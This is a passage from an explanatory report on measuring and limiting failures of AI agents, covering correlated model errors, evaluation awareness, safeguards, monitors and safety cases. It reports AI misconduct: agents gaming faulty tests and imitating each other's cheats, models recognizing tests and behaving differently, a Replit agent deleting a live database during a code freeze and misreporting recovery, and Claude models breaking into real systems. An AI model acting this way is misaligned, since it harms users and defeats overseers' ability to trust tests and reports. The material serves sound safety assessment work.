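Copies of one model are even more alike. They have the same weights, so for a given input they assign the same probabilities to every next word. Random sampling makes their answers vary around the answer the model tends to give, so if that answer is wrong, more copies will not correct it. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with 15 open models and 529 questions that require a rough numerical estimate. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and a random remainder. The remainders were uncorrelated,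 as expected, but they made up less than a tenth of the variation in a typical model's errors.

By the effective-sample-size formula, 30 copies were worth about 1.1 independent answers. Averaging their answers reduced the typical model's error by 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the copies had erred at random around the truth. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of the copies' answers by 93% but left their shared error unchanged, so agreement among copies is poor evidence that they are right. Most of these models were small, but the reason copies repeat a mistake applies to models of any size, and it also explains why all of Waymo's cars had the school-bus fault.

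Using different models helps less than one might expect, and the usual measure, the correlation between pairs of models, can overstate the benefit. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%.

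Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models each get half of their questions wrong, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, exactly as independence predicts. All three could still be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none:

| Share of questions | Wrong models, case A | Wrong models, case B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | All three | None |
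| 25% | Only the first | First and second |
| 25% | Only the second | First and third |
| 25% | Only the third | Second and third |

An assessor should therefore run all the models on the same questions and count the joint failures directly. The assessor should also read the questions that every model got wrong, because a mistake in the answer key can look like a joint failure. Even 17 joint failures give only a rough estimate of the joint failure rate, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%.

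### Opponents who look for weak cases

A failure rate is an average over the inputs a system happens to receive. Someone who wants the system to fail can choose inputs that exploit a weakness every time, even if that weakness almost never matters in ordinary use.

The clearest example comes from the board game Go, which the program KataGo plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to look for positions that KataGo handles badly. It won more than 97% of its games by leading KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing well. The method also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

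Go ought to be an easy game to defend, since the rules allow few moves and KataGo's developers knew what the attack looked like. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defenses:

- KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but after some retraining the attacker won up to 92% of games.
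- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program, won 81% of games at one setting.
- They built a Go program with a different kind of neural network. It lost to the same type of attack.

Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one, and amateur players easily learn to counter them. The defenses still made attacks harder, particularly when the defended program had more time to compute its moves. That may be enough when an attacker has little to gain. It is less likely to be enough for an agent that pays refunds, because a customer who finds wording that produces an undeserved refund can reuse it and share it.

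An assessor can test the system by hiring people, or training programs, to make it fail. If they do not succeed, the result means little unless the assessor knows how good they are at finding weaknesses. Kaur recommends also trying their methods on a model known to have the weakness they are looking for. Suppose a team succeeds in 90% of its campaigns against an unsafe model and 10% of those against an acceptable one. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. With a fixed set of prompts, the same evidence could require about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if an unsafe model fails on one in 1,000 and an acceptable one on half as many. A team that succeeds in 90% of campaigns against unsafe models and 85% against acceptable ones needs more than five failed campaigns to provide as much evidence.

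Each attack campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert tries 100 prompts in it, because the expert chooses each prompt in light of the last answer. After a repair, the assessor needs new attackers, since the Go results show that defeating the old ones proves little.

### New uses and new versions

Inputs can change without anyone being hostile. A company may offer its agent to new customers, or existing customers may start giving it different work. Kaur notes that a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in use unless something connects the test inputs to the inputs in use, because every failure could be on inputs the test left out.

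An assessor can partly connect the test record to a new use by sorting inputs into kinds. Suppose that 1% of the 10,000 independent test requests were in a foreign language, but 20% of a new customer's requests will be. With no failures in the 100 foreign-language tests, the failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 3%, which would mean failures on 0.6% of the new customer's requests. The bound has risen from 0.03% to 0.6%, a factor of 20, because foreign-language requests have become 20 times as common. In general, the bound grows by the largest factor by which any kind's share of requests increases, provided that the failure rate within each kind stays the same. If a kind was missing from the test, the old record provides no bound.

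Such gaps are common. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 requests from real users. On a standard measure of text similarity, the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. This is expected of tests that imitate attackers, and Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

A new version may also fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) argue in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* and related articles that a developer generally should not count experience as evidence if it was gathered before the last change that could affect safety. If testing is the only evidence, the count has to go back to zero after every repair. They add that rerunning the old tests until the system passes shows only that it is free of the faults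 those tests can find.

For an agent, changes that could affect safety include a retrained model, new standing instructions, an extra tool and wider permissions. Zhao and colleagues' calculation for cars lets an assessor count some of the old version's record towards a new one, but only as far as the assessor has independent grounds for believing that the new version is no more dangerous. A company that uses another company's model over the internet should also find out whether the provider can change it without notice, because otherwise the company will not know when its existing record no longer applies.

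One way to check that failures are still rare in a new version is to run it on recorded inputs and compare its actions with the old version's. People then need to judge only the cases where the two differ. If the new version takes the same action in 10,000 independent cases, any failures it has introduced affect less than about 0.03% of similar inputs. This works well for single decisions but poorly for long tasks, where one different step can change everything that follows.

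### Models that recognize tests

Even a test with perfectly chosen inputs can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test and behaves differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. For a random pair of one test record and one real record, the models rated the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than those companies' older ones.

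Sorting records on request is easier than noticing a test while taking it. To measure whether a model notices, researchers look for remarks about being tested in its written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite two findings from 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, saw such remarks in up to a third of the runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed. Anthropic reported that their frequency in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

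In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 made significantly more frequent remarks about being tested than its earlier models did. But the frequency depends heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found hardly any such remarks in its own tests. Written remarks also miss some cases. Anthropic said, also in June, that Claude Mythos 5 often recognized tests and did not always mention it.

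The evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. The same paper cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal state of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested, and the model then sometimes took more harmful actions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

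If recognition does change behavior, the error can be large. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests and never fails when it does. The measured failure rate will be a fifth of the real one, and 10,000 clean tests will be worth only 2,000, which raises the bound from 0.03% to 0.15%. If the model recognizes every test, a clean record provides no bound. (A model that deliberately hides dangerous behavior would be an extreme case.)

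Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real systems as simulated. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that they were not. By September Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", citing the uncertainty created by such incidents.

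*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that test scores alone cannot reveal a gap between a model's behavior in tests and in use, so an assessor needs a comparison. A developer can suppress the model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did, and check whether failures increase. Someone without access to the model's internals can ask it to distinguish tests from records of real use, as Li and colleagues did. Those records should come from the same family of models, because Li and colleagues found that which model produced a record accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings.

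The most direct check is to compare the failure rate in tests with the rate on real work that people still review, but this is impossible for work that nobody yet gives to AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many dangerous behaviors can occur only in high-stakes tasks, and a model could reasonably suspect that any such task is a test. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

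### Failures that spread between agents

Most evaluations test agents alone, so they can't show whether one agent's failure makes others more likely to fail. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this with programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was wrong, so correct code could not pass it. Agents had instructions not to cheat and to report the problem if they could not complete the task, but they could still pass by writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

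Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier work. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In a larger experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over several rounds and could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this difference may arise because some problems lead to more cheating than others. But in the team experiments, Vaid varied what otherwise identical agents could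 see, and those results leave little doubt that agents copy each other.

In another experiment, rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated. A check can therefore stop bad work from taking effect but leave it where other agents will imitate it. Warnings worked better, with cheating in the networks reaching 12% instead of 30% when honest agents pointed out the faulty test.

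The results do not apply to every model or task. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, all of the tasks involved programming with a faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

An assessor can run the same kind of experiment on a planned team by planting one failure and counting how many follow. If each failure causes *R* further failures on average, and *R* is below 1, one original failure leads to a total of

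1 / (1 − *R*)

failures. With an *R* of 0.5 the total is two, and with 0.9 it is ten. At 1 or above, failures keep spreading until they run out of agents to reach or somebody stops them. A company that can tolerate 1,000 failures a year could therefore allow only 100 original ones if *R* were 0.9, and tests of single agents would measure only the original ones.

### When an assessor can allow for dependence

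A statistician could reply that failure rates are still useful because dependence between failures can be measured. Survey researchers have worked with grouped samples for decades, and Knight and Leveson suggested that engineers could still reach a required reliability by using more versions of a program and modeling how often they fail together.

Correcting the estimate is a good reply when the assessor knows which runs belong together and has seen enough failures to measure how they cluster. Both conditions hold for templates, for sets of questions that several models answer, and for test teams with a planted failure. In each case the corrected estimate is worse than the original but still useful.

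The reply is much weaker for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment can justify assuming that such failures are independent. An assessor also can't measure the effect of a shared cause that nobody has thought of. And the correlation in past results doesn't show what an attacker will try next or how a model will behave when it doesn't recognize its situation as a test.

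The reply would help the company with 100,000 agents, but it has limits. If the company's safeguards stop all but one failure in 1,000 from doing serious harm, it needs about 110 million actions without a failure, or roughly one day's work. But an agent that misunderstands its task may get many actions wrong in a row. Suppose the 1,000 actions each agent takes in a day have a correlation of only 0.1. The company would then need 111 days without a failure by the effective-sample-size formula, or about 26 days by the beta-binomial model, either of which is manageable.

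Both calculations still assume that the agents fail independently. Koopman and colleagues list events that affect a whole fleet of cars at once, such as a clock change, a flood or Halloween costumes. A new tax rule could similarly affect all office agents at once. For such failures, each day counts as one trial, however many copies are running. By the rule of three, 111 days without a failure of this kind would show only that they occur on fewer than about ten days a year.

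## Limiting the damage a failure can do

A new tax rule or a faulty update can make every copy of an agent fail on the same day, and no test record can rule that out. The owner can still limit the harm, which depends on what the system can reach, how fast it acts, how soon somebody notices, and whether anyone can undo the result. Engineers can often build limits on these that are simple enough to check thoroughly, unlike the AI model itself. But somebody has to check them, and in each of the three incidents in this section, people relied on a limit that did not work.

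### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, mistakenly bought and sold so many shares in 45 minutes that the firm lost over $460 million. The router was conventional software, but it traded without anyone approving its orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains why nothing stopped it.

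Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 its programmers moved the part that counted how many shares of an order the router had already bought or sold, without retesting the old function. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so on August 1 that setting made the eighth server run the old code. The old code no longer kept count, so it continued sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, the router made about four million trades in 154 stocks.

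Knight could have prevented this or stopped it early. Between 8:01 am and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff generally did not read such messages. The account that held the unwanted shares had a position limit of $2 million, but no program enforced it. Staff monitored positions with a tool that gave no alerts, did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made them fail in the same way.

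Knight's router built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, or nearly $150 million a minute on average. At that rate, a program that blocked new orders once positions reached $2 million would have acted within about a second, faster than any person could reliably react. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in under a minute, and Knight would have lost about $7 million if losses had stayed proportional to positions.

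### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. According to SaaStr, the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters, but the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the platform could not enforce it.

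The agent could reach the live data because the app used the same database for development and for customers, which Lemkin had not realized. Afterward the agent wrote that restoring the data was impossible, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback function.

| | Knight Capital | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Stock exchanges, with no enforced limit on positions | The live customer database |
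| Speed | About 1,500 trades a second | Seconds for the whole deletion |
| Detection | Staff saw the positions at the opening but took 45 minutes to stop the orders | After the deletion |
| Recovery | None: the trades stood | Full, by rollback |

The outcomes differ mostly because of the last row. Lemkin's agent destroyed everything it could reach, and the harm was still small. But Lemkin recovered the data only because he tried the rollback after the agent had said it would not work. Owners should therefore find out how to restore their data before they need to, and from a source other than the agent.

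### Permissions, caps, backups and a safe stop

The most direct way to limit damage is to give a system access only to what it needs. An agent without access to live data cannot delete it, even if it ignores its instructions. After the deletion, Replit separated development databases from live ones and restricted the agent to development databases by default. According to Replit's current documentation, each published app gets its own production database.

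Narrow permissions take work to maintain because somebody has to change them whenever the agent needs to do something new. People avoid that work by granting broader permissions than the agent needs. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

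Spending limits have to cover totals as well as single actions. Suppose a fault makes the refund agent, which is capped at $500 per refund, pay $500 on ten claims a minute. If nobody notices for eight hours, it will pay out $2.4 million without exceeding the cap. A daily limit of $20,000 would stop it after 40 refunds, or four minutes. Knight's limit on the price of individual orders did not apply to the 212 orders that caused the loss, and Knight had no limit on the total that could block trades.

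Limiting how fast an agent can act gives people time to respond. If an owner can bear a loss of $20,000 and the staff need two hours to notice a problem and stop it, the agent should not be able to spend more than $10,000 an hour.

Backups make some failures reversible, such as deleting a file, but they can't undo a sent email, a payment or a leaked secret. Replit now offers daily backups, so a customer who restores one can lose up to a day's work. Restoring also replaces the current data, and a customer who picks the wrong backup needs Replit's support staff to undo the restore. An agent could do damage by restoring or deleting backups, so it is safer not to give it permission to do either.

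A safe stopping state is one in which a system does no further harm while people work out what went wrong. For Knight's router, that would have been disconnection from the exchanges, but the SEC found that the firm's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Claude Code stops automatically if its safety check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. It then asks the user how to proceed, or shuts down if no user is present.

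Stopping is not always safe. Waymo's cars blocked streets when they stalled during San Francisco's power cut, and an airplane cannot stop in mid-air. Such systems need something else to take control when they fail.

### A simple controller that takes over

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce a general method, in which a separate mechanism checks what the main controller is about to do and overrides it when necessary. The main controller can be a person or a neural network.

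One common form is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts:

- a high-performance controller, which does the job well but comes with no guarantee of safety
- a safe controller, which is simple and keeps the system out of danger
- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares a Simplex system to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, and says that the main difficulty is deciding when to switch. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but it is too late to brake. They therefore count a state as safe only if the system can stay within its limits from then on. So a Simplex system must switch to the safe controller while that controller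 can still prevent the accident.

A car approaching a wall at speed *v*, with brakes that slow it at a rate *a*, needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 30 meters per second (67 miles per hour) and a braking rate of 6 meters per second squared, that is 75 meters. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels another three meters between checks. To prevent a crash, the monitor therefore has to switch to the brakes when the car is at least 78 meters from the wall, even if the brakes respond instantly. If it switches much earlier, such as at 200 meters, it will keep interrupting a good driver.

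The evidence that such a mechanism works can remain valid after the model it guards against is replaced. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers do not have to verify the mechanism again when they change the main controller, and that a more complex main controller does not make the verification harder. A record of failure-free use, by contrast, can lose most of its value when a company updates its model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a Simplex-style layer to restrict what a large AI model may do, because fully verifying the model is infeasible. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers should still have some confidence in the main controller itself.

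Simplex suits a software agent only where someone can write a rule that defines what is dangerous, and where there is a safe alternative. If refunds exceed a daily limit, a program can hold the next payment for a person to check. If an agent deletes a file, a program can keep it in a recovery folder for 30 days. But no simple program can determine whether an email will mislead a customer. A person or another model has to check for that, and whoever is responsible for the monitoring has to measure how often it misses a misleading email.

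### What a proof can cover

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement for every input in a stated range. Researchers have often tried it on neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, because these networks are small and the requirement is clear.

ACAS Xu is a system that tells drones when to turn. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table so large that researchers proposed replacing it with 45 small neural networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that an early version of these networks would prevent near-collisions. They generously assumed perfect sensors, a drone that followed advice instantly, and another aircraft that flew straight at constant speed.

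The search started from every possible near-collision and worked backward, one second at a time, to see whether the networks' advice could have led there from a safe distance. It rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to keep the number of cases finite. It usually found a failure in less than a minute, and the original networks also failed in replays without rounding. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the other aircraft's path when the networks turned it back.

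Random testing could easily have missed these failures. In simulations where the aircraft began at different altitudes, batches of 1.5 million encounters averaged 0.07 near-collisions each. At that rate, about 93% of batches would have contained none.

Bak and Tran proved that the networks would always avoid a near-collision if the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the networks received rounded inputs. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the networks could fail to avoid one. The proof therefore supports using them only in the higher speed range, and only in a system that rounds their inputs.

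*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) studied eight neural networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, one for each possible previous piece of advice. It checked whether each network always chose from a set of actions that other researchers had proved safe. If a network did, the safety proof also covered it, for an unlimited time. Two networks passed and six failed. In one failure, the system advised a climb and then a descent, and a near-collision followed six seconds later.

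Those results cover only encounters with aircraft in level flight. When the other aircraft could climb or descend, even the two networks that were safe in level flight had failures. Teuber and colleagues also mapped all the unsafe regions for level flight, and engineers could use such a map to design a backup controller. The largest network they verified had 270 artificial neurons, so their method is far from able to handle a language model with billions of parameters.

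A proof applies to a mathematical model of the world, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it no longer holds if the real system behaves very differently. Even the computer running the network can differ from the model. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. They built networks that detected such details and changed their behavior in response, and these networks misled every verification program they tested. An ordinary network is unlikely to do this, but one from an untrusted supplier could.

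For most agents, verifying the limits makes more sense than verifying the model. A programmer could prove that a payment program never refunds more than $500 on a claim, and the proof would hold whichever model sent the requests. The proof would not cover gift cards that the agent can issue through a different program.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on a safeguard that relies on judgment. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's riskier actions before they take effect and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user authorized. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse from the agent cannot influence it. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported three tests:

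| Test | Number of actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |

Seventeen percent of 52 is nine actions, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%. The true figure could also lie outside that range, because the 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample excludes overreaching actions that nobody noticed.

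In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, asking an agent to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorize it to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic could have had fewer misses by accepting more interruptions. The classifier's fast first stage missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions but also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first stage flags, reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but let more overreaching actions through. A company with more to lose than the average programmer might prefer to use the first stage alone.

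### Approval fatigue

Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may be a step backward for someone who carefully checks every action. But few people check that carefully for long. Approval fatigue sets in, and they stop paying attention after approving one harmless request after another. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 937. Only the testers did worse as their sessions went on.

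Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command or change a file, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them for a whole task. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, and some of the rejections are surely about taste rather than safety. Still, the contrast suggests that people pay more attention to a few decisions with clear consequences than to a stream of small ones, so an owner would do better to save human approval for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo.

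Data from real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic conducted both studies itself.

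### Several safeguards at once

Since any one safeguard can miss a failure, engineers use several. If three safeguards each miss 10% of failures, and their misses are independent, 0.1% of failures get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that 2% of failures are of a kind that none of the safeguards can detect. Each still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 8.2% of the other failures. The share that gets past all three is

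0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 2.05%

That is about 20 times as many as the first calculation suggests, and adding more safeguards of the same kind barely helps:

| Number of safeguards | Failures that escape if misses are independent | Failures that escape with a shared 2% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |

Anthropic's comparison with testers provides a real example of overlap. The published totals are enough to work out how often the testers and the classifier missed the same command:

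| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, a difference too large to be due to chance. Apparently some commands were harder for both to recognize as dangerous. Using both would have reduced the number of missed commands from 116 to 110, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent.

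A safeguard is more likely to catch what the others miss if it works differently from them. Two AI reviewers may misread a user's message in the same way, since language models share many errors, but a spending cap applies whatever the message meant. Both reviewers let through the 110 commands that only destroyed data, but a backup would limit the harm from any of them.

### Testing the safeguards

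To show with 95% confidence that at most one failure in 1,000 escapes, an owner needs about 3,000 failures that the safeguards contained and none that escaped. This is the rule of three again, with failures in place of uses. A reliable system produces so few failures that collecting 3,000 could take years. (The company with 100,000 agents, which could tolerate 1,000 failures a year, would need three.)

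Testers can speed this up by planting failures, for instance by sending harmful commands to a copy of the system. But planted failures may not resemble real ones. Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of real overreaching actions but only 5.7% of artificial data leaks, so someone relying on the artificial test would have expected about a third of the real miss rate. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests covered different kinds of failure, but testers who plant failures also have to guess which kinds will occur.

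It is better to run all the safeguards on the same failures and record which ones caught each than to test each safeguard separately. Failures that only one safeguard stopped are a useful warning because they are more common than failures that escape them all. Separate tests would need fewer failures. About 30 without a miss would show that a safeguard misses fewer than 10%, so testing three safeguards would take only 90, and multiplying the results would give the desired 0.1%. But multiplying assumes that the safeguards miss failures independently, and separate tests would be unlikely to reveal that this assumption was wrong. If the safeguards shared a blind spot covering 2% of failures, a set of 30 failures would have a 55% chance of containing none from it.

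Repairs also need testing on new cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples and shared some of the attacks it missed with Anthropic, which then improved the classifier. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Testing a fixed limit, such as a spending cap, does not take thousands of trials, because the limit works the same way every time. Testers should try amounts just above and below the cap, look for every way the AI could spend money that bypasses it, and repeat both checks whenever the configuration changes.

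They should also ask what happens if the system behind the cap goes wrong. Knight had reviewed its controls the year before its loss. The reviewers listed the controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. When the SEC (2013) announced Knight's $12 million settlement, SEC enforcement official Daniel Hawke said brokers must ask of every component "what safety nets are in place to limit the harm it could cause."

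### An isolated test environment that was online

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models should have been isolated, and they were told they had no internet access, but according to the assessment, a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One incident affected 15 outside systems within about an hour.

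According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the partner company that built the tests knew about the mistake. Anthropic started looking in July, after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The earliest incident dated from January, and Anthropic's first search missed it. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

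The lack of reported harm until then was weak evidence that the isolation worked, because most test runs would have caused no harm outside the environment even with the connection open. Somebody could have checked the isolation directly by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before the tests began.

The isolation mattered more than usual because, to measure what the models could do, the testers had switched off the safeguards that come with released models. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". Its new rules require testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, state which systems are off limits, and monitor runs as they happen. Under the rules, testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", rather than as claims about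 the environment that may be false.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as mainly an operational failure. By September it also blamed the models' recklessness and biased reasoning. Both explanations count against the containment, which was meant to hold even if a model behaved badly.

Anthropic then checked whether its other safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyberattack filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and Claude Code's classifier would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning afterward would have missed the most serious one, because it accepted the model's written claim that its surroundings were simulated.

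## Combining the evidence and widening autonomy in steps

Testing an AI system and its safeguards produces separate findings, such as a failure rate on one set of tasks, a spending cap that held, and a monitor that caught most planted faults. The owner must combine these findings to decide whether the system may act alone. A safety case is the written argument for that decision, and it is easier to make if the owner proposes only a little autonomy at first.

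### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its top claim specifies the system, the use and the harm the owner will tolerate. Narrower claims below it together imply the top claim, and each needs evidence. A careful author also lists the doubts that could defeat each claim, and either answers them or acknowledges that they remain unanswered.

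Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the case for a conventional critical system documents a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are, and how engineers have dealt with each one. Nobody understands a large AI model that well, so whoever writes the case has to decide how much to trust the model. The case can rely entirely on the safeguards around the model or argue that training and testing have made the model itself safe, though most cases will fall somewhere in between. Engineers have long put little trust in bought-in software of uncertain origin, and they can treat an AI model the same way.

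### A safety case for a coding agent

Suppose an online shop wants a coding agent to change its live website without approval, about 2,000 times in six months. The top claim is that in those six months the agent will cause an average of at most one outage longer than ten minutes, and no permanent loss of customer data.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of the agent's changes are faulty | Engineers reviewed 300 changes and found no faults | The reviewers stopped reading carefully |
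| Monitoring reverses at least 95% of faulty changes within ten minutes | It reversed all 60 faults that testers planted | Real faults differ from planted ones |
| The agent cannot destroy data permanently | Testers tried to with the agent's own permissions, then restored a backup | The agent can start another program that has wider permissions |
| The first three claims will stay true for six months | The shop has fixed the model version and the types of change allowed | Other engineers alter the systems around the agent |

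Under the first two claims, 2,000 changes × 1% faulty × 5% missed gives one long outage. An author who made no claim about the agent's fault rate would have to assume that every change might be faulty. To keep the total at one long outage, monitoring could then miss no more than one fault in 2,000, and showing that would take about 6,000 planted faults instead of 60.

Doubts about individual claims also add up. If the shop is 95% sure of each of the first two claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10%. With ten such claims, it could be as high as 50%.

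The claim about monitoring is the weakest. The agent runs the shop's automatic tests before each change, so only faults the tests miss reach the website, and monitoring that looks for similar symptoms may miss them too. If monitoring missed 17% of real faults, as Claude Code's classifier did with real overreaching actions, the shop should expect 3.4 long outages. The shop could strengthen the claim by replaying the faults behind its past outages to see whether monitoring catches them.

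The table may also leave out whole hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers often draw the boundary of a system too narrowly, around the mechanism and the people who use it directly. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who studied a prescription-monitoring system and a face recognition system beyond that boundary and found hazards in both that nobody had recognized. At the shop, engineers who no longer review changes will gradually lose their knowledge of the code, which they will need when reversing a change doesn't work.

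### The objection from confirmation bias

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and stop when they have enough. Knight Capital's reviewers, for example, stopped once they had confirmed that its controls worked. The developer often writes the safety case and may not be able to release the product without it. A long, orderly document can also reassure a regulator more than its evidence justifies.

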